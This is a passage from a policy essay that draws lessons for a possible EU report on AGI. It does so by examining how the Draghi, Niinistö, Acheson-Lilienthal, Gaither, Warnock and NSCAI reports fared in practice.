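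The implementation rate also depends on what is counted. When Institut Montaigne used only the general recommendations and ignored legal difficulty, the rate rose to 37 per cent. A third tracker, from the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), concentrates on the most important policies. Vasques (2026), in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*, reports that JEDI put implementation at 26 per cent in September 2026, with none of the 30 key policies fully carried out.

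Figures for small categories can vary even more. Using the Observatory's data, Colliander (2026), in *Två år efter Draghirapporten*, puts defence at 78.6 per cent, including partial implementation, while Díez Catalán puts it at 53 per cent, most likely because they group the measures differently. For digital policy and technology, Colliander gives 6.4 per cent, while Institut Montaigne gives 23 per cent for its category covering AI, cloud services and advanced computing. People could therefore choose figures to support either the claim that Europe was acting on AI or the claim that it wasn't.

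Whether these rates are low depends on how long the work should take. Draghi attached a deadline to nearly every recommendation, averaging just under three years. Institut Montaigne calculates that his timetable implied a rate of 10 per cent after one year, 42 per cent after two and 84 per cent after four. The rates of 11.2 per cent after one year and 30 per cent after 20 months were therefore close to schedule. The think tank expects 60 per cent by the end of 2027, though it calls this forecast indicative. Assuming steady progress between the second and fourth years, Draghi's timetable implies about 68 per cent by then.

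But Draghi's team set those deadlines with the Commission, based on how long EU procedures usually take, so being on schedule means only that the EU is working at roughly its normal speed. If a report on AGI came out in mid-2027 and its recommendations took as long on average, they would take effect in the spring of 2030, when AGI may already have arrived.

Nestoras (2025), the Observatory's founder, answers some of its critics in *The 11% that shook Brussels*. He accepts that one year is too early to judge the EU, but says that the first count provides a baseline. Critics also object that the count treats all recommendations equally, and he replies that politicians should set the priorities. That's reasonable for a record of progress, but the headline figure is a poor measure of success because it gives a new guideline the same weight as common borrowing.

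Institut Montaigne's weights deal with part of this problem, but they measure how hard a law is to pass, which may have little to do with how much it would help the economy. The institute also counts legal texts, so a recommendation to create a fund counts as complete once the law exists, even if the fund has very little money. This may help explain why the officials it interviewed saw progress while business people noticed almost none.

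The European Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness* (2025) gives a more favourable figure, reporting that Draghi's most pressing recommendations directly inspired 90 per cent of the flagship initiatives in the Competitiveness Compass. This measures how much of the Commission's programme drew on the report, so it could reach 90 per cent with only ten initiatives even if the Commission ignored hundreds of recommendations.

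### Why the rates don't show what the report caused

Both trackers compare Draghi's recommendations with what the EU did afterwards. Measuring the report's effect would also require knowing what the EU would have done without it.

Some of the measures counted as progress since Draghi's report were under way before it. Institut Montaigne gives its highest score, 66 per cent, to priority actions on critical raw materials, the minerals that industry needs for batteries, magnets and chips. But most of those measures carry out a law that the EU adopted in April 2024, five months before Draghi published. Similarly, the Commission had proposed its European Defence Industry Programme in March 2024, and the Trump administration gave governments a strong reason to speed it up. The Commission's list of results since the report also includes a trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc, but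 talks on it began in 1999.

In the foreword to a European Commission document on simplification, von der Leyen wrote that the agenda had gained momentum since two reports, Draghi's and one on the single market by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. The dates alone don't show how much each report contributed.

The Commission may also have influenced Draghi's report. Its staff helped him write it, and he probably included some measures that their colleagues were already planning. A high implementation rate for those measures would show that he had good information about future policy.

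The rates can also understate a report's influence. Neither count would include a bad idea that a government dropped because of what Draghi wrote. A law that a government adopted two years sooner because of the report would look the same as one adopted on its usual schedule.

The best evidence that the reports had influence would be a measure that was unusual, absent from earlier plans and not prompted by an outside event. The draft merger guidelines come fairly close, because they add security and resilience to the factors officials consider when they review mergers, as Draghi wanted. But France and Germany had been asking for looser merger rules since 2019, when the Commission blocked a merger of their train makers, Alstom and Siemens.

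### The Niinistö report and the Preparedness Union

Von der Leyen gave Niinistö a similar task in March 2024. Finland has maintained its shelters and emergency stockpiles since the Cold War, so a former Finnish president was a natural choice. His report, *Safer Together*, appeared on 30 October 2024 with about 80 recommendations. It treats war, sabotage, pandemics and natural disasters as parts of one problem because hospitals, power grids and households have to keep functioning in all of them.

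Niinistö's best-known recommendation is that every household should be able to manage on its own for 72 hours. He also wanted at least 20 per cent of the EU budget to contribute to security and crisis preparedness. He called for a fully fledged EU service for intelligence cooperation and asked the EU to explore a preparedness law with common standards and long-term targets.

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief responded on 26 March 2025 with the Preparedness Union Strategy, which contains 30 key actions. In it, they adopted the 72-hour goal and Niinistö's idea of preparing for all hazards together. They also promised a strategy for stockpiling essential supplies, regular EU-wide exercises, a crisis hub to coordinate the Commission's response, and minimum preparedness criteria for services such as hospitals and telecoms.

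The more expensive and intrusive demands came out weaker:

- **Money.** The strategy did not adopt the 20 per cent share.
- **Intelligence.** It proposed to strengthen the EU's existing analysis unit, which depends on what national agencies choose to share.
- **Law.** It relied mainly on guidelines and criteria, without proposing the general preparedness law that Niinistö had wanted the EU to explore.

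As with the Draghi report, the Commission kept the proposals it could organise itself and softened those that would have required governments to spend money or give up control. Household supplies are a partial exception, because the EU can recommend keeping enough for 72 hours, but national authorities have to persuade people to buy the water and batteries.

Some of the follow-up came quickly. In July 2025 the Commission published strategies on stockpiling and on medical supplies for health emergencies. That month it also proposed €10.7 billion for civil protection and health emergencies in the 2028–34 budget. This is about half a per cent of the proposed total of nearly €2 trillion, although Niinistö's 20 per cent would also have included defence and other security spending. Governments and the Parliament still have to agree on the budget, and negotiations were due to continue into 2027.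 In November 2025 the Commission said it was considering a small intelligence cell within its own secretariat, far less than the service Niinistö described.

The strategy also included a commitment to complete, by the end of 2026, a comprehensive assessment of the risks and threats facing the EU. The assessment could usefully include AI emergencies, since it is meant to cover all hazards and several policy fields.

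Niinistö's influence is as hard to isolate as Draghi's. In September 2024, six weeks before his report was published, von der Leyen told her incoming crisis commissioner, Hadja Lahbib, to prepare a Preparedness Union Strategy. So the EU would very probably have had a strategy without the report, though perhaps a different one. The 72-hour goal is a better sign of his influence, because Finnish authorities were already using it in Finland. Niinistö's report has no public scoreboard as prominent as the Draghi Observatory, so outsiders will find it harder to notice when the Commission misses a promise.

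### Can a report succeed by changing the debate?

Negele and colleagues credit Draghi's report with changing how Europe discusses competitiveness, and there is some evidence for this. Von der Leyen says every member state and the European Parliament endorsed the report, and she wrote its agenda into her instructions to commissioners. In March 2026 national leaders approved a roadmap that requires key reforms, including the new company status and changes to capital markets, by the end of the year. Nestoras now treats the report as a promise to citizens, and journalists check each September how much of the report the EU has carried out.

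Draghi seems less satisfied. In a speech in May 2026 he said leaders had enough ambition, and blamed "what happens after ambition enters the machinery". In August he launched the Rhine Group with Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, to push for reform from outside the EU institutions. The group's chief executive, the economist Luis Garicano, said the reform agenda had got stuck, according to Colliander.

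It is too easy to defend a report this way. If the EU implements the recommendations, the report worked, and if it doesn't, the report changed the debate. The claim is only informative if some evidence could count against it, and at least four kinds could:

- **Language.** Researchers could compare government speeches, budgets and party manifestos before and after September 2024. If talk of competitiveness was already rising at the same rate, Draghi probably added little.
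- **Positions.** A changed debate should eventually change some minds. On common borrowing, the governments that objected were still objecting in mid-2026.
- **Drafts.** Officials' early drafts and interviews could show whether an idea entered a law before or after the report.
- **Pace.** If changing the debate prepares the way for laws, implementation should speed up later.

The fourth test has gone badly so far. According to Xinhua, the Observatory's rate of full implementation rose by 3.9 percentage points (about fifteen recommendations) between September 2025 and January 2026, but by only 0.6 points (about two) over the next six months. The slowdown may be temporary, since many laws were still under negotiation in the summer and leaders wanted the main ones finished by December. If the rate barely rises through 2027, it will be hard to argue that the debate was leading to action.

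A changed debate could also be valuable in an emergency. When governments suddenly wanted to spend more on defence, they already had Draghi's proposals for joint purchasing and European suppliers. A report on AGI might likewise go unused for two years and then give ministers a plan when they suddenly need one. To test whether Draghi's report did this for defence, someone would have to compare the emergency laws with the report and with earlier Commission proposals, and see which ideas came only from Draghi.

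For a report on AGI, the Commission could make such tests much easier by recording a baseline on the day it appoints the author. The baseline would list the AI measures already planned, their expected dates and budgets, and each government's position on the most disputed questions. Compiling it would take a few officials perhaps a month. Neither the trackers of Draghi's report nor the readers of Niinistö's have had a similar baseline.

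## What came of two American reports on nuclear weapons?

Nobody recorded a baseline for two American reports on nuclear weapons either, but governments have since declassified many of their secret papers, so historians can see what officials did with the advice. In March 1946 five consultants proposed that an international authority should run all dangerous nuclear work, but the plan failed at the United Nations. In November 1957 a much larger panel warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. The declassified papers show that this warning greatly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would build missiles.

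### From inspection to an international authority

In January 1946 the UN was setting up a commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a position to take there. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the necessary safeguards. The committee wanted the facts first, so it appointed five consultants who could work on the problem almost full time. David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric.

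Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* in just over seven weeks. In it, they recall that they began far apart and expected only to list alternatives, but ended up agreeing on one plan. Byrnes published the report as a basis for discussion, not as government policy.

The simplest idea at the time was to ban atomic weapons. But a country could sign a ban, run reactors for electricity and secretly use the plutonium for bombs. Most people who had thought about this wanted international inspectors, and the consultants began there too. They decided unanimously that inspection would fail if it was the only safeguard:

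- Inspectors can't look for a type of factory they have never heard of, so they would have to know as much as the people they were checking.
- A single uranium enrichment plant of one common type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff as well as read the meters.
- Few good scientists would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith.
- Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

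Barnard and colleagues drew a better approach from nuclear physics. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits exist in relatively few places. The list of dangerous activities was therefore short: mining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium, making plutonium and researching explosives. The group proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN do all of these itself. Countries and companies could do other nuclear work under licence, including medical research and some power generation.

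This would make an inspector's job much easier. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out where the output of every mine goes, whereas if only the Authority may mine it, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The Authority would also do research, which would attract good scientists and keep them up to date.

The consultants accepted that guards couldn't stop a country from seizing the Authority's plants on its own territory. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world. A seizure would then warn other countries and give the seizing country little advantage, since the others would have similar plants and stockpiles.

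The consultants were wrong about some of the science. They relied on "denaturing" the fuel to make licensed power stations safe, which meant treating it so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this isn't technically possible, although people believed it was. Doubts arose quickly, and by April 1946 General Leslie Groves had gathered leading bomb scientists to review the claim, according to the Department of State's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The main argument for controlling uranium didn't depend on denaturing, but without denaturing the Authority would probably have had to run more of the power industry than the consultants hoped.

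### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and on 14 June 1946 he presented his own version to the UN commission.

In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Countries would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over punishment. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, so there would be no time for a long debate.

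According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining, and insisted that a survey of Soviet uranium come first. The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan from its delegate, Andrei Gromyko.

| Issue | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | The Authority | The Authority, with more left to private firms | Individual countries |
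| When the US gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | Once controls and penalties are in force | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How countries deal with violations | Others respond, alone or together | Penalties agreed in advance | National law and Security Council action |
| Veto over punishment | Left to negotiation | Abolished | Kept |

Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the argument over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in the Security Council couldn't stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to give way.

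The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the whole system worked. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, how far its research had got and how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

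The consultants had foreseen this. They wrote that the order and timing "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls". But they left both to the negotiators, because the finished system would work equally well whatever order countries built it in.

### The Soviet objections and the vote

At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko accused the United States of trying to preserve its monopoly on atomic weapons. He complained that it would postpone a ban indefinitely, until countries had worked out an elaborate control system. He also said it was still making bombs to put pressure on others. He wanted the ban first, and pointed out that countries had already outlawed gas and germ warfare. He argued that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter and treat the great powers as likely criminals.

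The Soviet plan was just as one-sided. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months and then trust the Soviet Union not to build any. In the summer of 1946, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported Gromyko's view that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the delegation appeared to oppose any form of verification.

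Soviet leaders then changed their public position. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November, Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The new bodies would still have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

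At the end of December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate went on into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

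### Could the two sides have agreed?

Historians disagree about how much of this was Baruch's fault. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* for the view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. If so, the Soviet Union never received a serious offer, and we can infer little from its refusal about how it would have responded to the consultants' version.

Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, because their army had shrunk so much after the war. Verification was a problem for any plan, because controls strict enough to reassure the Americans would have frightened the Soviets. Surveyors who could search anywhere in the Soviet Union for uranium would also see airfields and factories that American bombers might later attack.

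Holloway's evidence also suggests that the plan would have failed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the programme, because Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up his own bombs.

Gromyko's recollection is weak evidence, since he was judging a decision whose outcome he already knew. The crash programme is better evidence, but a government that hoped for a treaty might still have kept working on a bomb in case the talks failed, as the United States did. An agreement in 1946 looks very unlikely under either plan. An earlier agreement is harder to rule out. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Neither leader did, so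 nobody knows how Stalin would have responded before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The consultants' analysis of inspection was sound, but it didn't produce a plan that both sides could accept. A report on AGI could make the same mistake if it designed an international regulator and left the order of concessions to diplomats. Its drafters would need to work out what each government gives up at each step, and how safe that government would be if the others then stopped making concessions. That work calls for experienced negotiators on the drafting team, and Negele and colleagues don't mention any.

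### A shelter study that became a review of nuclear strategy

The second report began with a much narrower question. In April 1957 the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, ordered several studies on how a federal shelter programme would fit with other civil defence proposals, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A panel led by H. Rowan Gaither produced one of them, usually called the Gaither report. More than ninety people worked on it.

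Their instructions also allowed them to look at the deterrent value of America's nuclear forces. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Gaither telling President Eisenhower that the group had concentrated primarily on this. The panel reasoned that shelters could only reduce the damage from a war, while a force able to survive a surprise attack might prevent the war.

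The Security Resources Panel (1957) delivered its report on 7 November, about six months after it started to form and a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. It warned that the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the main American nuclear force, were already vulnerable to a surprise attack in quiet times. By 1959 the Soviet Union might also have intercontinental missiles, against which the bombers would be almost defenceless. The panel wanted the government to:

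- get perhaps 500 bombers into the air within the warning time, spread the rest over more airfields and build shelters for them;
- increase the planned initial force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240;
- build fallout shelters across the country, but only do research on blast shelters, which people would have to enter before an attack;
- simplify the chain of command in the Pentagon and gather better intelligence on the Soviet Union.

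The measures to protect and enlarge the nuclear forces would have cost $19 billion over five years. Protecting civilians, the subject of the original request, was a lower priority and would have cost another $25 billion. In 1961, the most expensive year, the programme would have added almost $12 billion to a defence budget of $38 billion.

Eisenhower declined most of it, including the national shelter programme. He thought the United States could already deter an attack, and he worried that a lasting rise in military spending would harm the economy. But the administration went ahead with some measures, such as keeping bombers on alert and speeding up missile programmes.

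### How the alarm spread

The report was top secret, but its message soon got out. Two weeks after the panel delivered it, the panel's co-director, William Foster, spoke at a confidential briefing for business leaders, which the Committee for Economic Development published as *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* (1958). In December the Washington Post printed a detailed account of the report.

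The text stayed secret for another 15 years. According to The New York Times, which had asked for its release, the National Security Council refused in October 1972. The newspaper appealed to a review committee headed by Eisenhower's son John, which agreed to release it the following January. During those 15 years, the public knew that experts were alarmed but couldn't check their reasoning or see the panel's admission that it had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do.

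Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the belief came from comparing planned American missiles with mistaken estimates of how many the Soviet Union would build. In 1959 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

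By 1963, intelligence analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union deployed its first intercontinental missile on only four launchers at one site, according to an estimate published by the Office of the Historian. The Gaither panel's main warning was about a date, 1959, rather than a number of missiles. But four launchers could not have destroyed the American bomber force, and the Soviet Union was far from posing the threat that the panel wanted 600 missiles to match. Even in October 1963, near the end of the panel's five-year programme, the Soviet Union had only about 105 to 120 operational launchers, not counting its test site.

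Satellite photographs eventually corrected the error. In 1961 Kennedy, by then president, learned from new estimates that the missile gap was a myth, as Bird and others recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

The panel was only partly to blame for the mistake. One speaker at a 1976 US congressional hearing said that the Gaither report "invented the first missile gap", but the panel took its estimates from the intelligence agencies. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) acknowledges that those estimates contributed to the scare, but attributes it mainly to the impression made by Soviet missile and space launches from the summer of 1957. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though Sputnik would surely have frightened people without any report. The panel contributed by turning an uncertain estimate into a warning with a deadline, backed by ninety experts.

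For example, the panel noticed that the Soviet Union was building few long-range bombers and concluded that it was probably shifting its effort to missiles. This was a reasonable guess about priorities, but it didn't show how soon the missiles would be ready or how many there would be.

Some of the advice did not depend on the mistake. Keeping bombers on alert made sense given the bombers the Soviets already had, while the case for 600 missiles relied much more on the forecast. The panel's request for better intelligence also still looks sound, since better intelligence exposed the error.

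A report on AGI could go wrong in the same way if it claimed that a rival country was about to build a decisive system. Its authors should state which recommendations depend on that claim and what evidence would disprove it. They could also advise governments to approve expensive programmes in stages, with a new estimate before each stage. If the evidence must stay secret, a second group with access to it should check the estimate before ministers use it to justify spending.

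### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference is who owns the technology. In 1946 the American government controlled the bombs, the plants and the research, so it could at least offer to hand them over. Private companies now develop nearly all frontier AI. A president who promised to transfer the best models to an international body would first have to persuade, pay or force the companies to give them up. The companies could fight the transfer in Congress and the courts. Zaidi and Dafoe expect the private sector to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

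The economic cost of controlling AI would also be much higher. Nuclear power had no commercial market in 1946, so an international monopoly would have taken little from existing businesses. Firms around the world already use AI, and an authority that took over the most capable systems would run part of their daily work.

AI has no close equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips come closest because few companies can make them, but they have many harmless uses. The consultants could treat any unauthorised uranium mine as a danger signal, whereas an inspector who finds a datacentre still has to determine what it is being used for. A trained model is also easy to copy. An international authority might still control the largest training runs, but it could not recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

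The public mood is different too. The consultants wrote their plan seven months after atomic bombs destroyed two cities at the end of a terrible war, when many people were willing to consider radical ideas. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and its most serious dangers are harder to picture.

Mistakes about a rival's progress in AI could be easier or harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap. Companies sell their models, publish research and hire each other's staff, so outsiders know far more about foreign AI than Americans knew about Soviet missiles in 1957. But satellite photographs can't show what an unreleased model can do. A government can require domestic companies to let it test their systems, but for secret projects abroad it would have to rely on spies and guesswork.

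Of the consultants' points, the one about expertise applies best to AI. They thought that a control agency would fail unless its staff understood the technology as well as the people they were checking, and that good scientists wouldn't join an agency that only did policing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which combines research with testing, has avoided that problem.

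## How did the Warnock report and the US AI commission lead to law?

Two later inquiries into new technology got more of their proposals into law than the atomic consultants of 1946 or the Gaither panel. In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock studied fertility treatment and embryo research from 1982 to 1984, and Parliament passed an act based on its report in 1990. In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report in March 2021. By then Congress had adopted some of the commission's earlier recommendations.

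### What the Warnock committee had to decide

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. Her birth delighted many people and worried others. No country had a law on IVF. In July 1982 the British government asked the Warnock committee to consider recent and potential developments in human fertilisation and embryology, and to recommend policies and safeguards, taking account of the social, ethical and legal implications. According to Hansard (1984), the members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian.

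The committee could not reopen the law on abortion. This restriction was useful because some campaigners saw the regulation of IVF as a chance to overturn the 1967 Abortion Act. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, adds that because ministers wanted proposals for legislation, there was no point in recommending a law that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce.

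The committee's sixteen members met eighteen times in less than 21 months. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) found that they received evidence from nearly 300 organisations and professionals, and 695 submissions from the public. By November 1983 the committee and the government had received 8 letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. The committee would have recommended a ban if it had simply counted letters, but Warnock thought letters can easily give the wrong idea of what the confused, open-minded majority thinks, because people with the firmest views are usually the most vocal.

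### How members agreed on fourteen days

Many people first asked when life begins, whether an embryo has rights or whether it is a person. Warnock thought these questions looked factual but were about how people ought to treat an embryo. Nobody denies that an embryo is alive, for example, but so are eggs and sperm. The committee therefore asked directly how to weigh the destruction of embryos against what research could do for infertile couples and people with genetic diseases.

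Robert Edwards, a pioneer of IVF, argued that embryo research was right because embryos feel no pain and many people would benefit. Most members of the Warnock committee accepted the point about benefits. They rejected pain as the test and needed an age limit instead, because a pain test would have let scientists keep much older embryos alive under anaesthetic.

Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* uses declassified files to trace how the Warnock committee arrived at a time limit for embryo research. Civil servants suggested three possible limits: five or six days, when an embryo starts to implant in the womb; eleven or twelve days, when it finishes; and fourteen days. They also pointed out that new technology could overturn a limit based on how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive.

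Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, explained that most cells of the early embryo go on to form the placenta and membranes, and only a small group develops into a fetus. At about day 14 or 15, a line called the primitive streak appears on that group of cells. Occasionally two lines appear and identical twins develop. Before the streak appears, nobody can tell whether the embryo will become one individual, two or none.

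The committee spent the whole of 9 November 1983 on embryo research without agreeing on a time limit. A Home Office inspector had suggested 20 days, but a month later members agreed on 14.

The Warnock committee set a limit in days rather than relying on the primitive streak alone. Warnock explained in a 2008 interview that scientists might argue that a particular embryo was developing late, or that another stage mattered more, whereas anyone can count days. The 1990 Act forbids keeping an embryo once the streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest.

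Critics called the limit arbitrary, and the committee's own secretary, Jenny Croft, later described the justification as "a bit tortuous". Embryos develop gradually, so no single day makes an obvious moral difference. An American advisory board had already proposed the same limit in 1979. Franklin replies that a limit can work without following inevitably from the science. People wanted a limit they could understand and Parliament could enforce.

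The Warnock report's limit on embryo research was 14 days, a count that a laboratory can't change. A similar line is harder to draw for AI, because companies can partly get round the EU AI Act's threshold for training compute by using more compute for inference.

### The dissents

Seven members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed it altogether, and four objected to creating embryos specially for it. The strongest opponents argued that the law should protect an embryo like a person because it could become one. Warnock answered that an egg could also become a person if someone fertilised it, and nobody has a duty to make that happen. Opponents replied that scientists had deliberately created these embryos and then destroyed them.

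No compromise could satisfy people who wanted no research at all, so the committee published the majority's proposals with the dissents attached.

| Proposal | Position of the sixteen members | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| A body to license clinics and research | Opponents of research supported it too | The 1990 Act created one, which began work in 1991 |
| Research only up to 14 days | Three wanted no research | The 1990 Act made it a crime to go beyond the limit |
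| Creating embryos for research | Nine in favour, seven against | The 1990 Act allowed it under licence |
| A ban on surrogacy agencies | Two wanted to allow licensed non-profit agencies | A 1985 act banned only commercial agencies |

Franklin writes that all 64 recommendations passed into law more or less unchanged. This is a slight overstatement, because the majority had also wanted to ban non-profit surrogacy agencies, which the law did not do.

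Public agreement seems to have affected the speed of legislation more than agreement within the committee did. Warnock cites a magazine questionnaire in which more than 90 per cent of readers opposed commercial surrogacy, and Parliament banned commercial agencies within about a year of the report. Legislation on embryo research, which divided both the public and the committee, took six years.

Warnock didn't regard the dissents as a failure, because she thought a unanimous committee would have been unrepresentative and that people might have seen it as biased. Ministers also learned from the published dissents which proposal would cause trouble, something a carefully worded compromise might have hidden.

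### What the six-year delay cost and allowed

The government published the Warnock report in July 1984 and asked for comments by the end of the year. In a Lords debate that October, the health minister Lord Glenarthur said it would have been wrong to rush into decisions (Hansard, 1984). Lord Winstanley, a doctor, warned that technology might overtake any new law before Parliament passed it. But he and Lord Ennals wanted the government to set up the licensing body quickly, and Winstanley thought this would need very little legislation.

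Parliament would probably have banned embryo research if it had made a final decision straight away. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped experiments on IVF embryos. The bill failed because its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence.

Hammond-Browning attributes the change to scientists, who presented a united front while their religious opponents became more divided. Warnock and McLaren also lobbied almost constantly for the bill, according to Franklin. By 1990 the benefits were easier to see. A few days before the vote, a team in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened to avoid inherited diseases.

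The proposed regulator helped the Act pass as well. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff at fertility clinics, calls the regulator crucial because it made scientists accountable to the public. The government also drafted two versions of the clause on embryo research, one allowing it and one banning it, and let MPs vote according to conscience. The rest of the bill could therefore survive whichever version won.

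While Parliament argued, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. From 1985 it inspected clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit. MPs could therefore see roughly how the proposed system would work before voting on it. But the authority had no legal power to stop a clinic that ignored its advice. For six years patients relied on clinics' goodwill, and researchers didn't know whether their work would stay legal.

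Baroness Hooper told the Lords in 2007 that the process had taken almost ten years and that this was "right and proper". The Act's long life supports her view to some extent, but luck also helped. In the 1980s no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for 14 days, so the limit barely restricted research. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* describes how this changed in 2016, when two teams grew embryos almost to the limit and then stopped. Some scientists now want to go further. A limit is much easier to agree on before anyone has a strong reason to cross it, and governments could apply this lesson when they set limits on what future AI systems may do.

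Governments couldn't safely copy the six-year delay between the Warnock report and the law, because AI can change too much in that time. Voluntary licensing could again serve as a partial substitute until a law passed, but AI companies have much more money at stake than fertility clinics did, and one that didn't comply could gain a large advantage.

### The call for a similar commission on superintelligence

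In the House of Lords on 26 January 2026, Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked whether the government would consider a commission like Warnock's to establish ethical frameworks for superintelligence. She was concerned that the AI Security Institute was studying what AI does rather than what it should do. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the institute looks at the science and implications of AI and works with other research bodies on what AI could mean for society and the economy. She said this approach was "bearing great fruit" but didn't say whether the government would consider a commission.

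Harding's comparison is fair in one respect. The institute can measure whether a model deceives people, but its tests can't settle how much control people should be willing to hand over to AI. Warnock's committee dealt with this kind of question, and its mixed membership gave its answer more authority than an answer from a group of scientists would have had.

Harding also said that the committee had started long before many of the developments were possible. That was true of some techniques, such as cloning, but Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was already four years old. The committee could study the moral problem by looking at what clinics and laboratories were doing. A commission on superintelligence would have no superintelligent system to examine, so it would probably do better to start with the autonomous AI agents that companies already sell and then consider more capable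 systems.

### How the US commission got recommendations into law

The US Congress created the NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), a law firm's summary, says the commission had to review advances in AI for national security and report to Congress and the administration within six months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, became its chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, became vice-chairman. The leaders of congressional committees on defence, intelligence and commerce chose 12 of the 15 members. This meant that many of the politicians who would later decide whether to adopt the commission's recommendations had helped choose its members.

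The commission sent Congress interim reports and batches of recommendations during the two and a half years it took to produce its final report. In July 2020, for instance, members unanimously approved 35 proposals on subjects including research, military uses of AI and recruitment, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. The commission sent them to the president and Congress two days later.

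Congress could therefore use the commission's recommendations in the defence act for 2021, which became law two months before the final report appeared. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* reports that lawmakers put 19 of them into the act, including checking recruits' aptitude for computational thinking, funding AI research outside defence, and training human resources departments to develop AI talent.

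The count of 19 comes from Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, so it isn't an independent assessment. Nineteen would be 54 per cent of the 35 recommendations in the July batch alone. The commission had issued other batches too, so the true implementation rate must have been lower.

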